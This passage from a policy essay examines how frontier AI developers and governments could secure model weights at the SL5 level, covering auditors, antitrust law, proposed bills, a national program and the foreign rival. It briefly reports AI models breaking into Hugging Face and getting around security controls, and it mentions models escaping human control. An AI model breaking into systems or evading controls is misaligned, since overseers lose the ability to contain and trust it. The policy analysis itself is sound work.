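
Karnofsky was mainly discussing pauses, and the game may be different for security. SL5 is worth more to a company when its rivals adopt it too, which makes an assurance game more likely among American developers that fear the same thief. But this gives no incentive to a Chinese company that expects to benefit from the theft. There is little evidence, but the leading American developers are plausibly playing something between the first two games with each other, and the third with their Chinese rivals.

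### Proving security to a rival

In an assurance game, a developer could make a conditional commitment by promising to adopt a safeguard if its rivals are shown to have adopted it too. Anthropic's policy contains such a promise, which depends on strong evidence about every close competitor.

Such evidence is hard to get. A company that described its defenses in full would help a thief find the gaps. If it published only a summary, its rivals would have to trust it, even though it would have a reason to exaggerate. The evidence could also go out of date quickly, since an engineer could copy the weights to a less secure machine the day after an inspection.

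An outside auditor could solve part of this problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. The auditor tests everyone's models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the auditor notifies the other developers, who then pause too. The proposal isn't about security, but a similar auditor could inspect each company's defenses in confidence and tell the others only whether it passed.

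The auditor would need a shared standard to inspect against. Many of the requirements in the SL5 Task Force's draft are concrete enough to check. For example, an auditor could check whether an enclave has a network link to another building, or whether two fully vetted people are present in a secure room. But the draft lets each developer decide which models need SL5 and how fast data may leave the enclave, so two companies could both comply even if one kept its best model outside the enclave. A joint agreement would have to settle both points for all its members.

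Auditors can't easily establish that no other copy of the weights exists, or that the defenses would stop a real attack. A developer could let them hire hackers to attack its systems. Such a test could roughly match the attackers that SL3 should stop, and an expensive one might approximate those that SL4 should stop. No company could afford a realistic test of SL5. An intelligence agency could run a more realistic one, but it would probably not want to reveal its best methods to a company.

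Auditors could therefore probably confirm that a rival followed the SL5 rules, but not that the rules worked. That may be enough to sustain an agreement, because a developer that fears falling behind mostly needs to know that its rivals are accepting the same slowdown. An auditor can check this by seeing whether researchers are waiting for approval to run their code.

The auditor would also become a target, because its files would list the weaknesses of every company it inspected. It would need security about as good as theirs.

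In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead considers this a useful start but notes that it left out unreleased models. Letting a competitor's staff probe a developer's network would expose far more than these tests did, so an independent auditor seems more realistic for testing security.

### Can rivals legally agree?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. But they ordinarily treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. In the 2026 article, Felstead warns that a court might see a joint pause in AI development as a limit on output.

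An agreement about safeguards is probably easier to defend under antitrust law. Courts already apply the rule of reason to organizations that develop technical standards, so developers could likely write a security standard together. The legal risk grows if they also promise not to train or release a model until everyone meets the standard. SL5 is harder to defend because it slows research even without such a promise, and a plaintiff could argue that the agreement was meant to do so.

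Arguing that the agreement makes people safer might not protect it from an antitrust challenge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies.

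To trust each other, developers need precise commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A company that slows down entirely on its own takes little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Conditional commitments carry a risk somewhere in between. Each company publishes its own promise, but a plaintiff could describe one promise as an offer and the next as an acceptance.

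Four customers have already made this argument about the September statements. On September 18 they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) explains that the case rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance.

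Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and its policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. These are allegations, and public agreement with an essay may not amount to a contract or conspiracy. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even public discussion of a joint slowdown, especially because a successful plaintiff can collect three times the damages.

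### Proposed remedies

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could publish guidance on which kinds of cooperation they would accept. They withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 and, according to ProMarket, asked for public comments on new ones in February 2026. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but the answer often takes months.

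Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that guidance would not be enough, because it can't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. The customers' lawsuit, filed about six weeks later, supports this point. The article also cites a precedent from cybersecurity. In 2014 the two agencies announced that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but companies remained uncertain until Congress passed an explicit exemption in 2015.

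In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that Congress could copy that exemption or amend an existing law on joint research. That law guarantees that courts will use the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would allow such restrictions if they were temporary, open to review and clearly linked to a specific danger.

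The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, follows the cybersecurity model. It would let companies share information about certain AI risks and lend each other staff, software or hardware to address them. The risks include theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and the bill's definition of unauthorized access covers copying model weights. Companies could also agree to delay training or release if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

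The bill does not mention agreements to adopt a common security level. A joint promise not to train certain models without SL5 would seem to qualify, since it limits training in order to prevent theft. But the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase overall risk.

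The Just Security article is by people who helped develop the idea behind the bill and support it, so they are not neutral about whether it is needed. They acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also keep companies from cooperating, and an exemption would not change either.

Letting AI companies work together is politically difficult. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. By September, Senator Josh Hawley was telling a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to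 Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

Competition experts are also wary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of them for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety agreements need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. SL5 could restrict competition even if nobody intended it, because a small company would struggle to pay for shielded buildings and armed guards.

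Another expert thought a standards organization could handle safety concerns under existing law. If that is right, developers could agree on a security standard and an auditor now, and would need an exemption only for a joint delay. A law requiring SL5 would avoid the problem, because complying with a law is not collusion.

### What developers already do together

The SL5 Task Force is the main joint effort aimed at the highest level of security. It belongs to the Institute for Security and Technology and has about 50 participants in two groups. In one, decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers, data center operators and government look for obstacles. In the other, engineers and researchers work on the technical problems, with separate teams for machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel.

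The Task Force gives companies a common definition of SL5 that they could use in an agreement to adopt it, though a company can take part without promising ever to switch SL5 on. The Task Force also spreads the cost of research, and a chipmaker is more likely to add a security feature if several large customers want it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, deals with risks from advanced AI more broadly. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On March 28, 2025, it announced what it called a first-of-its-kind agreement for members to share information. In the 2025 paper, Felstead notes that the Forum has published very little about how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell how much the agreement has improved anyone's security.

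The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that because of competition law they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Companies could help each other by sharing suspicious account details and network addresses, which reveal little about their own models. If they hesitate to discuss that, they are far from negotiating a joint slowdown. The Forum's membership is also limited, as it includes no startups and SpaceXAI does not belong.

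### The joint move to new encryption

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies now aim to finish their own move to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption and digital signatures designed to withstand future quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses.

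The statement shows that two close rivals can coordinate a security announcement and set the same deadline. It is weaker evidence about whether they could agree on SL5, because switching to better encryption would be each company's best choice whatever the other does. The switch also shouldn't slow research much once engineers have made it, so neither company has to worry that the other will get ahead.

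The companies also had a finished standard to follow, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already published its post-quantum methods, while SL5 exists only as a partial first draft. Governments and businesses had been preparing for this change for years (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Outsiders can check some of the result by connecting to the companies' public servers and seeing which encryption methods they support.

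The legal and political conditions were easier too. The National Security Agency had called for an immediate transition three days earlier, and changing encryption doesn't require anyone to restrict output. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, backed the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Some of the preparation for SL5 has similar advantages. Developers could jointly ask chipmakers for better security features, or agree to keep weights off laptops, without slowing anyone's research much. But the ban on interactive coding near the weights slows a developer's work every day, and a rival that secretly ignored it would save that time.

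## What could governments change?

Unlike the parties to a voluntary agreement, a government can send inspectors into every company in the country and punish those that cheat. It can also supply things that no company can buy, such as intelligence about foreign spies. But it has much less power over developers abroad.

### Why companies spend too little on security

If a thief steals a company's model weights, the company will probably lose some business. But if the thief uses the model to build a weapon or attack hospitals, other people suffer most of the harm, and the company has little financial reason to take that into account. Economists call such harm an externality. In an essay on SL5 for IFP, a US think tank, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war, which wouldn't affect the company's profits until the war started.

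Suppose SL5 would cost a developer $15 billion and make theft 30 percentage points less likely. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, SL5 saves it $3 billion on average, so it's a bad investment. If the theft would do $100 billion of harm in total, SL5 is worth $30 billion to society, which is twice what it costs. (All these figures are invented.)

Competition makes this worse. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, points out that developers may have less reason to invest in security if they believe their peers aren't doing so. A government could deal with the externality by paying at least $12 billion of the bill in the example. But a subsidy wouldn't make up for the months a developer loses by working more slowly. To offset that delay, the government would have to slow the developer's rivals too.

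The RAND team also gives the case for leaving companies alone. Developers already want to protect their intellectual property, they have money and experts, and several have published security policies. This argument is fairly convincing for theft by criminals and competitors, which hurts the company directly. It is less convincing for theft by a state that uses the model for surveillance or weapons research, since the company might not lose any customers.

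### What a national program would supply

Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate a two-to-three-year program to make SL5 available, although each agency could usefully start its own part before then.

| Area | What the government would supply |
| --- | --- |
| Software | Methods for auditing code from the NSA, and research by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on rewriting insecure programs |
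| Chips | Protection against tampering that the government has not shared before, and sites for testing attacks on AI hardware |
| Suppliers | A map of the supply chain that covers single components and shipping routes, lists of trusted suppliers, and perhaps a reserve of critical parts |
| Staff | A screening process for AI workers and faster security clearances |
| Buildings | Small pilot sites, followed by full-scale secure data centers |
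| Testing | Realistic attacks every three months by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA |

Much of this would give private companies things they can't get with money alone, such as access to secret records. The staff screening might require changes to employment law, but Nevo notes that the rules for nuclear plants are a precedent.

In the quarterly attacks, the agencies would use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and would sometimes start with an employee's credentials. The company would then have to fix whatever they exploited, so an agency that used one of its undisclosed flaws might no longer be able to use it against real targets. This gives agencies a reason to hold back their best methods, which would make the test less realistic.

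The government would own the full-scale data centers, and companies would help run them, as they do at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Taxpayers would presumably pay most of the cost, which would be tens of billions of dollars. Developers could also use the program's tools in their own buildings.

Even if the program started today, it would finish between late 2028 and late 2029, no earlier than the SL5 Task Force's target date. The pilot sites might open sooner. The program also wouldn't require anyone to adopt SL5. Nevo leaves open whether the government should later require SL5, reward companies for adopting it, or let them decide.

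### Lessons from other industries

The RAND team compared US security rules for several other groups, including chemical plants, nuclear reactors, electric utilities, hospitals, companies that handle payment cards, and government contractors. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The team couldn't tell which rules produced the best security, because little information is public about how secure the regulated companies are. The study is better evidence about what makes companies comply.

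The electricity industry is probably the closest parallel to a group of AI developers targeted by the same thief. In 1965, a power failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States without electricity. The industry then set up a body to write voluntary reliability standards, but it had no legal power and some companies didn't fully follow them. The largest blackout came in 2003, and two years later Congress made the standards enforceable.

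A careless utility can cause blackouts for its neighbors, so utilities have a direct reason to want strict rules. A careless AI developer can let a state steal a model nearly as good as the leader's, but rival developers may gain customers from the embarrassing theft. If voluntary standards failed for electricity, they will probably do worse for AI security.

Letting companies assess their own security also worked badly. Health regulators relied mainly on self-assessments for years, and when they began auditing a sample of organizations, they found that many lacked basic protections for patient records. The Pentagon let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until auditors found in 2019 that some hadn't even set up multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work. Under their published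 policies, AI developers also largely judge their own compliance.

The penalty for not meeting security rules differs between industries. A nuclear plant can't operate without a license, so its owner has to comply, but a contractor that dislikes the rules for classified work can give up that work. Mitch and colleagues describe a possible scheme that would require AI developers to meet security standards before federal agencies could use their models. A developer willing to go without government customers would not be bound by it. Under present rules, a company can sell models to agencies through an approved cloud service without applying the full set of security controls to its own development systems, where a thief would find its unreleased models.

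The RAND team's strictest scheme would require a new law. An institute in the Commerce Department would set standards, inspect developers, and have government hackers attack their systems. In the most serious cases, fines would start at $10 million and could grow by, for example, $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion over a year. The team would cap the total at a share of the company's revenue, perhaps 2 percent. A developer in a close race might decide that staying ahead was worth the fine. The institute could also suspend the training of new models, which would probably be a stronger deterrent because the company would lose the time it had hoped to gain by cheating.

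Regulators would need enough inspectors to carry out such a scheme. Between 2010 and 2023, the US office that investigates breaches of health privacy lost 30 percent of its investigators, while the number of incidents and complaints rose substantially. At one point it had 60 investigators for more than a million organizations. AI would be easier to regulate because there are only a few frontier developers, so an inspector could get to know each one well. But regulators would have to hire people who understand both AI and espionage, and developers are competing for the same people.

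Governments can specify exactly what a company must do, or set a goal and let the company decide how to reach it. Detailed rules are easier to check, but companies may do only what the rules require and stop thinking about security. Goals are more flexible but require an inspector to judge whether the company has done enough. The RAND scheme combines detailed rules at about SL3 with goals at SL3 to SL4 for the most powerful models.

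That falls short of SL5. Inspectors can't confirm that SL5 would stop a real attack, so a law requiring it would have to rely mostly on detailed rules, such as a ban on network links out of the enclaves.

### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, but the company chooses how strong that protection is. As passed, the law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, far less than the cost of SL5.

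OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes federal rules, treats New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as part of the same approach, sharing requirements with California's.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, outside attackers without state backing, and any others they expect. A company that expects states to attack it would have to include them, but the code does not require all signatories to meet a particular RAND security level.

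SB 53 and the EU code do not clearly require protection against the most capable states, and neither does the New York law if it follows SB 53 as closely as OpenAI suggests. A law that enforces a company's own promises can also discourage ambitious ones, because a developer that promised SL5 in its framework could face penalties for missing it, while a rival that promised and achieved SL3 would not.

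In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of four bills that OpenAI had backed, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The four bills cover independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats, and children's use of chatbots. Better auditors could eventually help check security, but none of the four bills is mainly about protecting model weights.

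The bipartisan Senate bill from July would allow companies to cooperate against theft but would not require any level of security. In a letter, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to set federal safety standards and test models more rigorously for security threats (Johnson, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, October 14, 2026). The letter has no legal force, but it shows that both parties have some interest in mandatory rules.

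### Proposals from late 2026

OpenAI's June proposal would require companies to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, hire an outside auditor every year, and report any unauthorized access to sensitive weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block their release. Approved outside experts would also periodically assess companies' security and the powerful models they use internally. These assessments matter because a company may use a model internally for months, and it could be stolen before the pre-release test.

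The proposal does not specify a security level, so its value would depend on the standard officials later chose. If they chose SL3, the law would mostly require what the leading developers are already trying to achieve.

OpenAI pressed harder for government rules after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. In September, it asked Congress for mandatory rules before it adjourned, including stronger cybersecurity requirements and prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. In *Out of Bounds*, a 2026 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Aalok Mehta argues that the break-in exposed deep flaws in both the developers' security and the government's oversight.

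OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, is mainly about helping defenders use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models. OpenAI wants governments to require AI developers, the services that run their models, and the people who use them to secure the systems they each control. This would help address Anthropic's concern about weak security at outside computing providers. OpenAI also promised concrete proposals on the pace of AI development.

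Amodei's November plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would go further by requiring risk assessments and outside testing, placing evaluators inside the companies, and letting the government block risky training. A developer with a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

Such a wait could be a good time to raise security, because slowing down would set the developer back less while its model could not yet do research. But 90 days is only half the time the SL5 Task Force allows for the switch. A company that had met Stein-Perlman's target of about three months could manage it. The power to block training might be even more useful, because the government could refuse to let a developer train a very capable model outside a secure facility.

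David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies bending regulation to serve their own interests, as Axios reported in December. Large companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, so the criticism is more convincing for those parts of the plan than for the wait. The wait would first delay whichever company had the strongest model, and rivals could use those months to catch up.

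*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes independent examiners inside AI companies, like those who oversee large banks and nuclear plants. Government scientists and security agencies would define hazard levels for AI, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories, and set safeguards for each level within six months. This could settle when a model becomes dangerous enough to need SL5, which the SL5 Task Force's draft leaves each developer to decide.

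| Tool | Does it bind every domestic rival? | Can anyone check compliance? | Who pays? | Does it reach foreign developers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure laws such as SB 53 | Only large developers | Partly, against the company's own plan | Companies | Only those that operate where the law applies |
| Security as a condition of federal contracts | No, a company can decline the work | Yes, through outside assessors | Companies, and perhaps agencies through higher prices | Only those that sell to the government |
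| National SL5 program | No, unless a law requires its use | Partly, through realistic attacks | Mostly taxpayers | No |
| Mandatory standards with inspections | Yes, above a set threshold | Yes for detailed rules, only partly for resistance to states | Companies, with taxpayers funding the inspectors | Mostly no |
| Power to block training | Yes, if it covers every frontier developer | Probably, with evaluators inside companies | Companies, mainly through delay | Mostly no |
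| Agreement with another state | Only if each country passes its own rules | With difficulty | Each side | Yes, if both sides comply |

A national program and mandatory rules would work well together. The government could pay for much of the preparation and require every frontier developer to be ready for SL5 by a certain date. When one developer approached a dangerous level of capability, all those with similar models would switch to SL5 at the same time, so no developer would have to slow down alone or years early.

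### The foreign rival

A national law would solve much of the problem with domestic rivals. Suppose the leading American developer has a year of work left, another American company is a month behind it, and a Chinese company is six months behind. Suppose also that SL5 slows a company by 20 percent, and that China will certainly steal the best American model that SL5 doesn't protect.

| Who adopts SL5 | Leader finishes after | Chinese company finishes after | Result for the leader |
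| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 12 months | 12 months, with the leader's model | Level |
| The leader alone | 15 months | 13 months, with the second company's model | 2 months behind |
| Both American companies | 15 months | 18 months | 3 months ahead |
| Both, while China also slows by 20 percent | 15 months | 22.5 months | 7.5 months ahead |

With the law, the leader finishes ahead of China instead of behind it. But it still loses half of its original lead, because the Chinese company doesn't slow down. The law also looks worse if theft is less certain. With a 40 percent chance of theft, the leader would keep an average of 3.6 months of its lead if nobody adopted SL5, slightly more than the three months it would keep under the law.

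A government can slow a foreign company in ways that a developer cannot. OpenAI wants the United States to strengthen its controls on chip exports and close known loopholes. If this slowed the Chinese company by a fifth, the result would match the table's last row. The effect might fade as China built more of its own chips.

Security in friendly countries also matters because a state could steal a model from a developer in Europe as easily as from a careless one in California. Anthropic wants countries to harmonize their rules, including what they accept as evidence that a model is safe, so that companies and governments don't compete by lowering standards.

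An agreement with China in which both countries adopted SL5 would demand much more of the United States, because China doesn't need to steal models from its own companies, and the Chinese developers that publish their weights have no reason to guard them. The United States would get more from a Chinese promise to slow down, apply certain safeguards, or stop stealing models.

All three promises would be hard to verify. A victim may never notice a theft, so it can't be sure that the thefts have stopped. Inspectors could check for a slowdown if they could see what the other side's data centers were doing, but SL5 would make American data centers much harder for foreign inspectors to enter. The two countries would need to develop a way to monitor computing that didn't expose the weights or the research.

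When Anthropic called in June for the option of a slowdown, it wrote that a slowdown would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to take part. Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), thinks the warning is justified but that the company underestimates how hard such arms control would be.

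The two governments have since started talking. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

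None of these points addresses the theft of model weights or a slower pace of development. The incident channel may still help, since two governments that report accidents to each other get some practice exchanging sensitive information. But a developer deciding on its security this year can't count on Chinese restraint.

### Would a treaty reduce the need for SL5?

In Anthropic's view, members of a credible safety regime wouldn't have to guard their model weights against each other. If China and the United States both joined, developers might only need to protect their weights from weaker states and criminals, and SL4 or lower could be enough.

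If governments agreed on safeguards for AI, the theft of a model would do less harm. A state that stole a model would still have to apply the safeguards to it, and if the agreement also limited how fast members could develop AI, the thief couldn't use the model to get ahead. Members might still spy on each other, as countries often have while observing arms control treaties.

That is reasonable for accidents, such as a model escaping human control, but less convincing for deliberate uses that the regime doesn't forbid. A state could follow every safety rule and still use a stolen model to watch its citizens or plan military operations. It could also copy the weights while the agreement held and use them freely if the agreement collapsed. Developers would be wise to stay ready for SL5 even under a treaty, though they might not have to follow its most time-consuming rules every day.

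### Objections to government action

Government help with security could give the state too much control over AI. If a company's best model ran in a government-owned data center, officials could shut it down or demand to use it, and the company would have trouble refusing. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cited undefined national security concerns when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes the order as another episode in a difficult relationship that also includes Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA. Earlier that year, the company lost federal business because it refused to drop its limits on military use.

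A government already has many ways to pressure a company, so keeping it out of security wouldn't stop it from giving the company orders. But possessing the weights would give it more power than giving orders does. Someone who worries about AI helping a small group seize power should prefer a program that strengthens companies' own buildings to one that moves their models into government buildings. Under the RAND scheme, a five-member board nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would make major enforcement decisions. A separate regulator would offer some protection, though less if one party controlled both the presidency and the Senate.

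Strict rules can also protect large companies from new competitors. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The RAND team found that firms with fewer than 50 employees already struggle with the rules for classified work and defense contracts, and some give up that work. Meeting SL5 would cost far more than meeting those rules.

Anthropic would spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, and most lawmakers would probably want to do the same. But an exemption based on a company's size would be dangerous, because a small company might build a model nearly as good as the leader's, and a state could then steal it. It would be safer to exempt companies whose models are much less capable than the leader's, and to let a small company with a dangerous model use a shared government site like those in Nevo's plan.

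Rules can also fall behind attackers. When government auditors reviewed the program for chemical plants in 2020, they found that officials hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. The program's legal authority then expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce it. AI and hacking change much faster than chemical plants. A law that listed today's best defenses could leave companies spending money on outdated measures that don't stop newer attacks.

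The threshold that separates dangerous models from harmless ones can also become outdated. The RAND team suggests, as an example, strict rules for any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed to train an equally capable model every eight months, a developer could match such a model two years later with an eighth of the computing power. Under the RAND scheme, the new model would fall into the middle tier, where companies face yearly audits but don't have to plan for attacks by states. A regulator could avoid this by testing what models can do, but the tests are becoming less reliable, as Anthropic found with Model 2.
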